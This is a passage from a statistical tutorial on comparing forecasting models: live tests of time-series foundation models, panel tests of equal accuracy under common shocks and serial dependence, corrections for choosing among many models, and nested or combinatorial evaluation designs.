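The airport figures show the same division into seven methods and five. Among the seven, the errors of TimesFM-2.5, a large neural network, varied by almost the same amount as those of the seasonal naive method, a one-line rule. The errors of the other five models varied far less. This would happen if the seven had to forecast an extreme day that the five did not. Wen and colleagues state that they rank each pair of models only on forecasts that both completed, but their main results do not appear to come from such a comparison. The robustness measure has the same fault as the CRPS ranking, so it cannot explain or confirm the reversal.

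Two other rankings in the same paper support this suspicion. One compares each pair of models only on forecasts that both made, and requires at least 30 shared forecasts from five datasets over seven days. On CRPS, Chronos-2 led the foundation models with an average win rate of 0.634, followed by TiRex at 0.615 and Moirai-2.0 at 0.546. A rate of 0.5 means a model wins as often as it loses. On squared error, TimesFM-2.5, TiRex and Chronos-2 were within 0.012 of each other at the top. These are nearly the same leaders as in the static benchmarks.

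The other ranking follows CRPS over weeks 27 to 30. In the standard calendar those weeks run from 29 June to 26 July, almost entirely after the month in the main results. First place moved between Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS, a forecasting version of a model for tables. Moirai-2.0, the winner in June, did not lead in any of the four weeks. Real change between June and July could explain this, but inconsistent scoring is the simpler explanation because it also accounts for the odd figures in the table.

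The leaders therefore probably kept their places, and the changes within the leading group are the kind that chance would produce among models of similar quality. The static benchmarks could still be affected by leakage. If every foundation model had seen part of the test data, all their scores would be too good, but their order might hardly change. A live ranking cannot reveal this because it compares the models with one another, not with their own earlier scores.

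All the foundation models can also fail together. Wen and colleagues plotted a sharp drop in the flow of the Potomac River that all the models they highlighted were too slow to follow. Several models also underestimated a sudden rise in pollution in Shanghai. Common shocks like these lower the accuracy of whichever model an analyst has chosen.

### Other live tests of the same models

*TS-Arena* reports results for 186 series on electricity generation, demand and prices from Germany, Finland and the United States. Its first results come from a replay of 2025 rather than a live test, but each model was included only from its release date, so its developers could not have trained it on the outcomes. The replay produced more than 5,000 rounds of forecasts and 3.9 million test points. Chronos-2 came first with an Elo rating of 1,289, followed by TiRex with 1,270 and Moirai-2.0 with 1,263. As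 in chess, a model gains points by beating another, here on average error in a round, and gains more for beating a strong one.

The published uncertainty intervals for the three models extend roughly 70 to 100 points in each direction, and they overlap. *TS-Arena* calculates them by replaying the same rounds in 500 random orders, because an Elo score depends on the order of the matches. Every replay contains the same days of the same year, so the intervals do not measure uncertainty about new periods. They also do not shrink with more rounds. The seasonal naive method has a wider interval than Moirai-2.0, although it took part in 5,105 rounds and Moirai-2.0 in 1,150.

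TiRex had a lower average error than Chronos-2 in that test, at 0.682 against 0.732 on a scale relative to a naive forecast, but the two averages cover different seasons because TiRex entered after its release in May 2025 and Chronos-2 after its release in October. The ratings avoid this problem because they use only rounds in which both models took part.

Garza, Rosillo and colleagues (2026), in *Impermanent*, forecast four kinds of event on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The events, such as new bug reports and new followers, come from 400 popular projects, which gives 1,600 series at each of four time scales. In results up to 12 February 2026, the four foundation models took the top four places. TimesFM-2.5 led clearly on CRPS, with an average rank of 2.0 among 11 methods, while Moirai-2.0, TiRex and Chronos-2 averaged between 4.2 and 4.3.

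Like the running example, this panel covers many series over a short time. The hourly forecasts began on 8 February, four days before the results. The daily forecasts began on 4 January, with one forecast date a week. A GitHub-wide event in those weeks, such as an outage or a burst of automated activity, would have affected most of the 1,600 series at once. Garza and colleagues call the results an early snapshot and expect the rankings to shift as forecast dates accumulate.

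The next table takes the four models that appear in all these tests and ranks them against one another. The ranks come from CRPS, except in *TS-Arena*, where they come from the Elo ratings.

| Test | Data | Chronos-2 | TiRex | TimesFM-2.5 | Moirai-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three static benchmarks | Fixed historical series | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| *TS-Arena* | Energy, 2025 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Garza and colleagues | GitHub activity, to February 2026 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
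| Wen and colleagues, main results | Ten mixed datasets, June 2026 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Wen and colleagues, shared forecasts only | Mixed datasets, latest results | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The differences between rows come partly from the kind of data. TimesFM-2.5 was best on GitHub activity and last of the four on energy. This may be a lasting difference between domains, like the unit components in a panel. If so, its GitHub result would be a useful guide for forecasting software activity but a misleading one for electricity demand. One snapshot per domain is not enough to distinguish such a difference from chance variation in that period.

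The gap between the leading foundation models and simple methods was more stable. In the energy test, the leaders rated more than 300 points above the seasonal naive method, which under the Elo formula means winning about 85 percent or more of their comparisons with it. On GitHub activity, all four ranked above every statistical method on both point forecasts and CRPS. Large differences in accuracy can persist in new periods and data even when the order of the top models changes. But both versions of one foundation model, VisionTS++, rated below the seasonal naive method on energy.

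TiRex is second or third in every row of the table. Choosing it for that consistency would mean applying a new selection rule to scores already known, and consistency across five overlapping comparisons can also be luck. An analyst who records the choice first could check it against the coming months of the same live tests.

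## Tests that allow for dependence and for many models

A live test produces new evidence only as fast as new periods arrive. Meanwhile, an analyst can check whether a model's lead in the existing test period is larger than luck would usually produce. This requires a standard error that allows for common shocks and serial dependence, and a threshold that allows for the number of models compared. With only two models, the threshold needs no such adjustment.

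### Two models and many periods

The standard test of equal accuracy, the Diebold-Mariano test, divides the average loss differential by its standard error. Qu and colleagues extend it to panels as follows:

1. Average the loss differentials over all units in each period, which leaves one number per period.
2. Treat these numbers as a single time series. Its mean is the test score.
3. Estimate the variance of that mean from the series itself, allowing for correlation between nearby periods.
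4. Divide the mean by its standard error. A ratio beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5 percent level.

The third step uses the Newey-West estimator. Write γ_j for the covariance between values of the series that are j periods apart, so that γ_0 is its variance. Then

variance of the mean = (γ_0 + 2Σ(1 − j/J)γ_j) / T

where the sum runs over the lags j below a cutoff J. The weights shrink towards zero as the lag grows, which keeps the estimate from becoming negative.

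Suppose a candidate's average loss differentials in the eight quarters are −9, −7, −8, −2, 1, 0, −5 and −4 points. Their mean is −4.25, about the lead that the best of the 20 equal models gets from luck alone. Their variance γ_0 is 11.9 and their lag-one autocovariance γ_1 is 5.7. With J = 2, the cube root of eight (the rule in the simulations by Qu and colleagues), the variance of the mean is (11.9 + 5.7)/8 = 2.2. The standard error is 1.49 and the t-statistic is −2.9. Dropping γ_1, which statistical software calls clustering by period, would give a standard error of 1.22.

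The test allows for any pattern of correlation between units because the averages already reflect it. If a shock pushes all 200 regions the same way in one quarter, that quarter's average moves by the full amount, and the series of averages varies more from quarter to quarter. The analyst doesn't need to know which regions are correlated or how strongly.

In exchange, the test needs many periods. The normal approximation in the fourth step and the estimates of the autocovariances improve as T grows, but not as the number of units grows. The proof also requires dependence between periods to fade as they get further apart. If the eight quarters above came from the running example with an autocorrelation of 0.5, the true standard error would be 2.29, and the Newey-West figure of 1.49 would be about a third too small.

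### Two models and few periods

A simpler test divides the test period into K blocks of consecutive periods, averages the loss differentials in each block, and runs an ordinary t-test on the K block averages. It needs no estimate of autocorrelation. The critical value comes from the t-distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom and is much larger than 1.96 when K is small.

Qu and colleagues justify the test with a result from Ibragimov and Müller (2010). If the block averages are independent and normally distributed, the test rejects a true hypothesis at most 5 percent of the time with as few as two blocks, even if some blocks are noisier than others. At the 10 percent level, the guarantee holds only for up to 14 blocks.

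Here is the test on the same eight quarters:

| Blocks | Standard error | t-statistic | Needed at 5 percent (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of one quarter | 1.31 | −3.25 | 2.36 |
| 4 of two quarters | 1.76 | −2.41 | 3.18 |
| 2 of four quarters | 2.25 | −1.89 | 12.71 |

Only the version with one-quarter blocks shows a significant lead, and its assumption that blocks are independent is the least accurate. With an autocorrelation of 0.5 between quarters, the period components of adjacent blocks have a correlation of 0.375 when each block has two quarters and 0.21 when it has four. Longer blocks bring the standard error closer to the true 2.29, but they leave so few blocks that almost no lead could be significant.

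The sign-flipping test also uses the block averages. If the two models are equally accurate in every block, and each block average is as likely to fall a given distance above zero as below it, then reversing the sign of any block average gives an equally likely result. The analyst adds up the block averages under every combination of signs and counts how often the total is larger in absolute value than the observed one. The four two-quarter averages above are −8, −5, 0.5 and −4.5, which add up to −17. Only two of the 16 combinations give a larger total (−18 and +18), so the p-value is 2/16, or 0.125.

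With so few combinations, the p-value can take only a few values. A value of zero means only that every block favoured the same model, which happens by chance 12.5 percent of the time with four blocks and 6.25 percent with five. With five blocks or fewer, zero is the only p-value below 0.05, so the test rejects a true null hypothesis more often than its stated 5 percent.

Both block tests assume that the block averages are independent and roughly normal. Qu and colleagues derive normality from having many units, but a shock that hits every unit does not average out across them. In the earlier example with loadings of 1 and 0.8, the period component depends on the square of the shock, so its distribution is skewed however many units there are. Averaging over time within a block reduces the skewness, but the simulations by Qu and colleagues used blocks of at least five periods, and eight quarters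 contain only one block of that length.

### How often the tests reject wrongly

Qu and colleagues simulated panels in which two forecasters were equally accurate and counted how often each test found a difference at the 5 percent level. The table gives their results for 100 units and 50 periods. They did not list the Newey-West test by name, but they included an equivalent test from *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data with Applications to OECD* (Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper comparing the OECD and the IMF. That test sums covariances over every pair of units, which is algebraically the same as using the period averages.

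| Simulated dependence | Test that assumes independent units | Newey-West on period averages | t-test on 5 blocks | Sign flips on 5 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation of 0.5, units independent | 11% | 12% | 5% | 6% |
| Autocorrelation of 0.8, units independent | 27% | 28% | 7% | 8% |
| Shocks shared within five groups of units | 74% | 10% | 5% | 7% |
| Group shocks and a global shock | 85% | 10% | 5% | 7% |
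| Two common factors in the loss differentials | 80% | 7% | 4% | 5% |

Averaging by period removes most of the error caused by common shocks, but strong serial correlation remains a problem for the Newey-West test. The block tests handle both when they use five blocks of ten periods. With ten blocks of five, their rate of false findings rises to 12 percent when the autocorrelation is 0.8, because shorter blocks are more strongly correlated with their neighbors. The sign-flipping test's rate is slightly too high with five blocks, which matches the 6.25 percent calculated above.

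Analysts sometimes group the units instead, for example by continent, and run the t-test on the group averages. This again treats dependent data as independent, since a global shock affects all the continents. In the simulations with a global shock, this test found false differences 14 to 18 percent of the time with five groups and 27 to 30 percent with ten. Qu and colleagues correct it by estimating the covariances between the group averages over time and transforming the data to remove them. This brings the rate back to about 5 percent but makes real differences harder to detect. The test on blocks of time had as much power as any other test with a correct error rate.

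### The IMF against private forecasters

Qu and colleagues applied these tests to IMF and Consensus Economics forecasts for 1990 to 2019, covering growth in 85 countries and inflation in 86. Positive t-statistics favour the IMF.

| Date of forecast | Growth, period averages | Inflation, period averages | Inflation, one-year blocks | Inflation, five country groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the previous year | 0.98 | 2.08 | 2.21 | 1.05 |
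| October of the previous year | 0.49 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 0.90 |
| April of the target year | 0.93 | 3.66 | 3.69 | 2.28 |
| October of the target year | 0.00 | 2.79 | 3.19 | 1.40 |

The critical value is about 2 in the first three columns of results and 2.78 in the last. The IMF had no detectable advantage on growth. It was clearly better on current-year inflation, and both results would remain significant after a correction for the eight comparisons in the first two columns. The test on country groups shows no significant difference, partly because it has only five observations and partly because the IMF's advantage varied across groups. For current-year forecasts, the IMF was significantly better in the former Soviet countries and in a group combining developing Asia, the Middle East and Africa, but no better in the advanced economies.

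The same study compared the IMF's next-year growth forecasts with a simple autoregressive model. For the April forecasts, the tests on period averages and one-year blocks found no significant difference (p-values of 0.15 and 0.18). When Qu and colleagues used three blocks, covering the years before, during and after the financial crisis, the sign-flipping test gave a p-value of 0.00. They describe this as very strong evidence and suggest that grouping years by economic events adds power. But with three blocks the p-value can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and it is 0 a quarter of the time when the models are equally good. Here it means that the IMF did better in all three blocks, which is weak evidence by itself.

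### Common factors and groups found in the data

Akgun and colleagues also offer a test that models the dependence between units. It extracts the common factors from the loss differentials, estimates how much they contribute to the variance of the overall average, and adds the variance of what remains. In their simulations with two common factors, 100 units and ten periods, it falsely found a difference 8.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.45 percent for the test on period averages, so modelling the factors made almost no difference. These simulations had no serial correlation, which makes both tests look better than they would with it.

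The factor-based test can also fail where the simpler test works. When only neighbouring units resembled each other, the usual criterion for choosing the number of factors tended to select none in large panels. The factor-based test then became the same as the test that assumes independent units, and its false rejection rate was 11 to 13 percent for 100 units.

Akgun and colleagues found no significant difference between the OECD and the IMF for either the G7 or the other countries. They then used k-means, an algorithm that sorts units into groups with similar averages, to form two groups from the loss differentials themselves. With these groups, the difference was significant in every test.

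The algorithm produces such differences even when none exist, because it puts countries where the OECD was lucky in one group and those where the IMF was lucky in the other. Akgün, Pirotte and colleagues later measured this effect in *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters* (2026), using simulated panels of 80 units in which the forecasters were equally accurate for every unit. A test that treated the estimated groups as known in advance found a difference in 82 to 100 percent of cases, and longer panels made this worse.

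Their remedy, selective inference, accounts for the grouping. The procedure moves the two groups' averages closer together and further apart, reruns the algorithm at each distance, and records the distances at which the algorithm still finds the same groups. The p-value is the probability of a distance at least as large as the observed one, given that it is among those recorded. Combining this procedure with a test of the overall average reduced false findings to between 4 and 6 percent.

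The correction greatly reduces the test's power. When the groups differed but the differences cancelled out overall, the corrected test detected the largest simulated differences in 48 percent of panels with 200 periods, while a test using the true groups detected them every time. Forming the groups on the first fifth of the periods and testing on the rest was also more powerful than the corrected test. But when relative performance reversed halfway through, so that the two forecasters were equally accurate over the whole period, a version of this sample-splitting test that divided the panel in half found a difference in up to 95 percent of cases.

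They also compared 13 ways of forecasting monthly exchange rates with a simple autoregressive benchmark, using 86 currencies and 238 months. Treating the groups as known gave significant differences for all 13 methods. The selective test found differences almost only for the nine methods whose overall average already showed one. An exception was the forecast of no change, which was much worse than the benchmark on average but slightly better for 68 of the currencies. Its poor average came from a few countries, such as Nicaragua, whose currencies depreciate steadily.

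### Testing the best of many models

Choosing groups after seeing the loss differentials is much like choosing a model after seeing the scores. For models, the standard solution is to compare the best candidate's lead with the largest lead that luck alone would produce among all the candidates. White proposed this in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (2000), and Hansen refined it in *A Test for Superior Predictive Ability* (2005). The Python package arch, which provides such tests, lists both papers in its *References*.

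White's test works as follows on a panel:

1. For each candidate, compute the average lead over the reference model in every period, and then over the whole test period. Record the largest overall lead.
2. Build an artificial test period by drawing blocks of consecutive periods at random, with replacement, until it has the original length. Each period brings along all its units and all the models' scores.
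3. Compute every candidate's lead in the artificial test period and subtract its original lead. This imposes the hypothesis that no candidate differs from the reference. Record the largest result.
4. Repeat the second and third steps several thousand times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the largest result exceeds the best original lead.

Resampling whole periods preserves the common shocks, and resampling blocks of consecutive periods preserves some of the serial dependence. Each draw keeps the scores of all the candidate models together, so the test also adjusts for how similar the models are.

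White's version loses power when some candidates are noisy or poor. In the earlier example, ten steady candidates have a standard error of 0.87 points and ten exposed ones have a standard error of 2.18. The exposed candidates determine how large a lead can arise by chance, so any candidate needs a lead of about 5.6 points to be significant. For a steady candidate, that is more than six standard errors. Hansen divides each lead by its own standard error before taking the maximum, so a steady candidate needs a lead of 2.4 points and an exposed one needs 6.1.

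Hansen's second change concerns candidates that are clearly worse than the reference. White's third step treats them as equal to the reference, so they raise the threshold even though they have no chance of winning. If all the errors were independent, adding 80 such candidates to 20 serious ones would raise the threshold from 2.80 to 3.28 standard errors. Hansen's test keeps these candidates' original deficits, so they seldom produce the maximum. With eight periods, it keeps the deficit of any candidate more than about 1.2 standard errors behind the reference.

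These tests show only whether the best candidate beats the reference. A stepwise extension by Romano and Wolf (2005) identifies the other candidates that also beat the reference. It sets aside each candidate that passes and tests the rest against a lower threshold.

The same idea works for units. *Do Any Economists Have Superior Forecasting Skills?* (Qu, Timmermann and Zhu, 2020) develops tests for finding skill among many forecasters, variables and periods while controlling for luck. One of these tests compared growth forecasts from the IMF and Consensus Economics. For forecasts made in October of the target year, it gave a p-value of 0.01, although the overall t-statistic was 0.00. The IMF's forecasts were therefore probably better for at least one country, though no better on average.

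Resampling cannot make up for a short test period. For the eight quarterly averages used above, drawing quarters one at a time gives a standard error of 1.22 points and drawing them in pairs gives 1.48, but the true standard error in the running example is 2.29. The threshold in all these tests would therefore be too low.

### A set of models instead of a winner

Sometimes there is no natural reference model, and the analyst only wants to know which candidates could be the best. *The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) describes how to find a set of models that contains the best one with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95 percent. The analyst first tests whether all the models are equally accurate, resampling whole periods as before. If the test rejects equality, the analyst removes the model with the worst standardised score and tests the rest again. The procedure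 stops when the test no longer rejects, and the remaining models form the set.

Like a confidence interval, the set is smaller when the data are more informative. With the 20 equal models, a correctly calculated 95 percent set contains all 20 about 95 percent of the time. If their errors are independent and have the standard error of 2.29, the best and worst models typically differ by 8.6 points in the test period. But a version of the test based on the largest gap between any two models would need a gap of about 11.5 points to remove a model.

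A set that contains most of the candidates is a sign that the test period is too short or too noisy to rule them out. One of those models may still be much better than the rest. The set also gives no reason to prefer the best-scoring model to another member that is easier to run or explain.

A small set of remaining models is convincing only if the resampling was done correctly. An analyst who drew region-quarter rows at random would use a standard error of 0.51 instead of 2.29 and begin removing models at a gap of about 2.6 points. With the 20 equal models, the procedure would discard many that were as good as those it kept.

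### How good is the winner?

A test of whether the winner beats the reference does not measure the size of its advantage. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) addresses this. An ordinary confidence interval around the winner's score is wrong because it ignores that the analyst chose this model only for its top score.

Their method uses the distribution of the winner's score given that it won. If the candidates' errors are independent, this is a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's score, since a lower score would not have won. Suppose the winner leads the reference by 4.3 points and the runner-up leads it by 3.2, as is typical for the 20 equal models with common shocks and serial dependence. The corrected estimate of the winner's lead is then 1.5 points, because a model with that true lead would be equally likely to score above or below 4.3, given that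 it beat 3.2. Unlike the shrinkage estimate in the section on picking the best of many models, this estimate makes no assumption about how true leads vary across candidates.

The ordinary 95 percent interval for the winner's true lead runs from −0.2 to 8.8 points, but the interval that accounts for the selection runs from about −14 to 8 points. The lower end is so low because the runner-up was close, so even a much worse model could have won by the same narrow margin. Andrews and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid interval that also uses a wide band valid for all candidates at once. With their suggested settings, it cannot extend below about −4 points in this example.

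### Testing the 20 equal models

When there are common shocks and serial dependence, the best of the 20 equal models leads the reference by 4.3 points on average. The t-statistic for this lead is 1.9 with the correct standard error of 2.29, compared with 8.4 with the naive standard error of 0.51. A t-statistic of 1.9 would be significant in a one-sided test at the 5 percent level for a single model fixed in advance, where the critical value is 1.64. For the best of 20 independent candidates, the critical value is 2.80, so the lead is not significant. If none of the candidates were better than the reference, the best would lead by at least 4.3 points about 46 percent of the time.

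The next table shows how often the best of the 20 models would be judged significantly better than the reference under different combinations of corrections. The last row has the correct rate by design.

| Standard error | Critical value | Lead needed | Winner passes by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 (rows independent) | 1.64 (one model) | 0.8 | over 99.9% |
| 0.51 (rows independent) | 2.80 (best of 20) | 1.4 | 99.8% |
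| 1.50 (common shocks only) | 2.80 (best of 20) | 4.2 | 49% |
| 2.29 (shocks and serial dependence) | 1.64 (one model) | 3.8 | 64% |
| 2.29 (shocks and serial dependence) | 2.80 (best of 20) | 6.4 | 5% |

Correcting for the number of models does almost nothing to prevent false discoveries if the standard error ignores dependence. If the standard error allows for common shocks but not for serial dependence, the analyst still makes a false discovery about half the time.

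The critical value of 2.80 applies when the errors are independent and the standard error is known. If every pair of leads had a correlation of 0.5, the critical value would fall to about 2.6. Having to estimate the standard error raises it considerably. For a t-test on four blocks with a simple correction for 20 candidates, it is 7.5. The candidate with the eight quarterly averages above has a t-statistic of 2.4 on that test, and would need a lead of about 13 points to pass with the same variation between blocks.

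### Low power and what a failure to reject permits

A threshold of 6.4 points protects against selecting a model that won by luck, but it can also exclude good models. The table gives the probability that a candidate with a given true lead exceeds the threshold, assuming common shocks, serial dependence and known standard errors.

| True lead | One candidate, 8 quarters | 20 candidates, 8 quarters | 20 candidates, 32 quarters |
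|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 22% | 3% | 12% |
| 3 points | 37% | 7% | 36% |
| 5 points | 70% | 27% | 90% |
| 8 points | 97% | 76% | over 99% |

A candidate that would reduce the loss by 3 percent for years has a 7 percent chance of passing this test with eight quarters of data. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take about 73 quarters, or 18 years. When the candidate does pass with eight quarters, its measured lead is at least 6.4 points, more than twice its true lead.

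A failure to reject therefore does not show that the candidate is no better than the reference. A 4.3-point lead with a standard error of 2.29 is compatible with both no advantage and a large one. An analyst who reports "no significant difference" should also report how large a difference the test could have detected.

A non-significant result can justify keeping the existing model when switching is expensive, because the evidence for a gain is weak. That reasoning depends on which model is the reference. If the organisation already used the candidate, the same eight quarters would give even less reason to replace it with the reference model. When switching costs nothing, significance is the wrong standard, and the analyst does better to choose the model with the highest expected lead after shrinkage, even if that lead is small and uncertain.

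## Designing an evaluation that measures performance in new periods

A significance test shows whether the winning model's lead is larger than luck would usually produce, but it does not correct the winner's inflated score. To avoid that inflation, an analyst can evaluate the selection rule as well as the selected model. A rule such as "use the candidate with the lowest average loss so far" gives a forecast for every region in every quarter, so the analyst can score it like any other forecasting method, on quarters that had no influence on the choice.

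### Scoring the selection rule

A nested rolling-origin evaluation works as follows:

1. Write down the candidates, the loss function and the selection rule before scoring anything.
2. At the first origin, fit every candidate on the data available then. Apply the rule to the scores of earlier forecasts whose outcomes are already known.
3. Forecast the next period with the chosen candidate. When the outcome arrives, record the loss differential against the reference model.
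4. Move the origin forward, refit the candidates and apply the rule again to the longer record. The choice may change.
5. Average the recorded loss differentials.

The average is an estimate of what an organisation would have gained by following the rule in real time. It does not describe any one model, because the rule may choose different models at different forecast origins.

Suppose the analyst of the 20 equal models makes the first choice after four quarters and records the results for quarters five to eight. If the quarters are independent, the nested estimate, which is the chosen models' average lead, has an expected value of zero. This is correct, whereas the ordinary winner's score over all eight quarters averages 2.8 points. If the candidates' true leads vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner's score averages 3.4 points and the nested estimate averages 0.9. The model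 chosen on all eight quarters has a true lead of 1.0 on average, so the nested estimate is slightly too low, because the earlier choices used less data. It is also imprecise, with a standard error of about 2.1 points, because it uses only four recorded quarters.

Machine-learning researchers use the same idea in nested cross-validation, where inner folds choose the model and outer folds score it. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) has five of each because scoring the winning pipeline on the sample used to choose it would have biased the estimate upwards. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) adds that every decision, including choosing predictors and filling gaps in the data, has to use training data only. With five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 settings, nested cross-validation takes 5 × 5 × 20 = 500 model fits. The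 rolling version needs fewer, because scoring 20 candidates at eight origins takes 160 fits and the nested evaluation then reuses the stored scores.

The test blocks should be as long as the organisation will keep its chosen model. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) fixes all choices before each block and allows no retuning within it. Block length matters when good conditions persist. With an autocorrelation of 0.5, the best of the 20 equal models after eight quarters still leads by about 1.6 points in the ninth quarter, 0.8 in the tenth and 0.4 in the eleventh. An analyst who chooses again every quarter would record an average lead of about 2 points in quarters five to eight, although no candidate has a lasting advantage. That average is right for an organisation that also chooses again every quarter, but far too high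 for one that keeps its chosen model for years.

Even a good evaluation often fails to pick the best model. Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque (2026), in *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting*, used seven validation schemes to choose among ten neural network designs on 11 collections of series, then checked the choices on later data. In the main experiment, 30 percent of the series appeared only in the later data. The schemes picked the best design 15 to 36 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a random choice. With 11 collections and three random seeds, that is 5 to 12 successes in 33 attempts, so the differences between schemes may be noise. The chosen design's error was only about 2 to 5 percent higher than the best design's. When every series was present from the start, splitting by time led to the most accurate forecasts.

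*Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) found that selection seldom picked the best model across 3,111 series, but the average loss of accuracy was between 0.28 and 0.58 percent. The loss from missing the best model is small when the leading candidates perform about equally well.

### Choosing on every half of the history

A rolling evaluation uses each period in only one order. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, proposed a method that uses every period for both choosing and testing, which they call combinatorially symmetric cross-validation:

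1. Make a table with one row per period and one column per candidate, containing each candidate's performance in each period.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of blocks of consecutive periods.
3. List every way of choosing half of the blocks. Sixteen blocks give 12,870 ways.
4. For each one, find the best candidate on the chosen half and its rank among all the candidates on the other half.
5. Calculate the share of splits in which that candidate ranks below the median. This is the estimated probability of backtest overfitting.

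Bailey and colleagues express the rank as log odds, λ = ln(ω/(1 − ω)), where ω is the rank divided by one more than the number of candidates. A higher rank is better, and λ is negative when the result is below the median.

If selection is useless and the periods are independent, the estimated probability of overfitting averages 50 percent, because the chosen candidate is equally likely to land in either half of the ranking. In one example, Bailey and colleagues tried 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule on 1,000 days of random prices. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, which looked highly significant, but the estimated probability of overfitting was 55 percent. When they added a real monthly pattern to the prices, the estimate fell to 13 percent.

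The method needs only the table of scores, and eight quarters give 70 splits. But all 70 come from the same eight quarters, so they cannot show how the candidates would do in a kind of quarter missing from the record. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot detect a break outside the data. They put the estimation error with 12,870 splits below one percentage point, but their formula treats the splits as independent. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) objects that the same blocks appear repeatedly in the test halves, which makes the results highly correlated.

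Serial dependence also makes selection look better than it is. When adjacent quarters fall in different halves, a candidate that wins on one half by luck tends to do well on the other too. With the 20 equally good models and an autocorrelation of 0.5, the winner would rank below the median in only about one split in six, so an analyst would conclude that selection works well. Longer blocks reduce this effect but leave fewer splits.

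| | Nested rolling origin | Combinatorial cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| Periods used for choosing | Earlier ones only | Any half, including later ones |
| Result | Average lead of the chosen models, in points | Share of splits in which the winner falls below the median |
| Test results from eight quarters | Four quarters, if the first choice uses four | 70 overlapping splits |
| Main weakness | Imprecise with few origins | Ignores the order of events |

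A rank also doesn't measure how much the candidates differ. If all of them are equally excellent, the probability of overfitting is high even though any choice would be fine. Bailey and colleagues warn against choosing the model that minimises this probability, since it would then become one more score to overfit. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) cites a 2024 comparison in which a related combinatorial method limited overfitting better than other designs, although rolling tests remain the standard way to simulate trading. For a panel forecast, the nested result is more useful for the decision because it is in the units of the loss. The combinatorial result takes little computation and can serve as a warning. A value near 50 percent is a good reason to distrust the ranking, but a low value is only weak evidence that the ranking will hold in new periods.

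### Where to spend the data

Eight test quarters give a more precise estimate if they are far apart. With an autocorrelation of 0.5, spacing them five quarters apart, so that each season appears twice, lowers the standard error from 2.3 points to 1.5. Using the quarters in between as well lowers it further, to 1.2 points for 32 consecutive quarters. Separated test periods therefore make sense mainly when refitting the models takes a lot of time or computing. They also keep one event from deciding the whole comparison. However, models at the earliest origins have little history to learn from, and their scores may reflect conditions that have since changed.

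Extra quarters also help more than extra regions, as the section on correlated units showed. Babii and colleagues prove that forecasts of an aggregate improve as the number of countries grows, but their proof assumes that the countries are independent. Rules of thumb about sample size can also mislead when units are correlated. Bailey and colleagues cite advice against holding out data when there are fewer than 1,000 observations. The running example meets that threshold with 1,600 test rows, but they cover only eight quarters.

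The usual gap between fitting and testing must also apply to the scores used to select a model. If an analyst makes one-year-ahead forecasts every quarter, the newest forecast with a known outcome at the start of 2026 dates from the start of 2025. Selection at that point that relies on scores for later forecasts uses future information, even if every model was fitted correctly. Garza and colleagues space their forecast dates exactly one horizon apart and always leave out the latest one, because its outcomes may be incomplete.

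Analysts who dislike the result of a nested evaluation can change the candidate models or the selection rule and run it again. After several rounds, even the nested average is optimistic. A final test period avoids this bias and measures the outcome of the whole process, provided that the analyst looks at it only once, after the last decision, and changes nothing afterward.

Bailey and colleagues object that a held-out period does not account for how many models the researcher tried. This is a serious problem if the researcher keeps trying models until one does well in both the selection period and the held-out period. It is not a problem if the researcher tests a single model once on the held-out period, because the earlier attempts did not use those quarters and so cannot affect the model's luck in them. Their objection about memory is harder to answer, because an experienced researcher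 already knows what happened in the held-out years.

Holding back data leaves less for choosing and fitting the model, and *Does Data Splitting Improve Prediction?* (2013) examines whether the gain from not reusing data makes up for this. In the running example with both kinds of dependence and true leads that vary by 1 point, choosing on four quarters instead of eight lowers the chosen model's true lead from 0.75 to 0.60 points. A final period of four quarters has a standard error of 3.0 points, so it can reveal a leak or a programming error but can hardly measure a lead. Some luck from the selection quarters also carries over into the final period. The best of the 20 equal models leads by 5.5 points in the first four quarters and still by 1.1 in the next four. Each quarter left empty between the two periods halves that 1.1-point lead.

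Choosing from fewer candidates makes the winner's score more accurate but does not by itself improve the forecasts. With a τ of 1 and both kinds of dependence, the top-scoring model of 20 has a measured lead of 4.7 points and a true lead of 0.75, while the top-scoring model of five has a measured lead of 2.9 and a true lead of 0.47. Cutting the list at random therefore makes the chosen model's forecasts somewhat less accurate. Cutting it with older data, or because some candidates make no sense for the problem, removes models that were unlikely to be good.

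The analyst should keep the quarterly scores of every version, including abandoned ones. Bailey and colleagues compare hiding failed attempts to dropping patients from a drug trial after learning that the drug did not work for them. Adding hopeless candidates also distorts the estimate by making the winner's rank look better. A small number of attempts can produce an impressive result by chance. Bailey, Ger and colleagues (2014) report in *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance* that with five years of daily data, the best of 45 independent and worthless strategies will more likely than not have a Sharpe ratio of at least 1.

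### Alternatives to picking the winner

An organisation can keep its existing model unless a candidate has a clear lead. It can also shrink the scores before comparing them, as in the section on picking the best of many models. The table shows the average true lead under each policy in the running example, which has eight quarters, both kinds of dependence and true leads that vary by 1 point. The threshold of 4.6 points is two standard errors.

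| Policy | Average candidate equals the reference | Average candidate is 2 points worse |
|---|---|---|
| Always adopt the top scorer | 0.75 | −1.25 |
| Adopt it only if it leads by 4.6 points | 0.45 | −0.07 |
| Adopt it only if its shrunken lead is positive | 0.75 | 0.00 |

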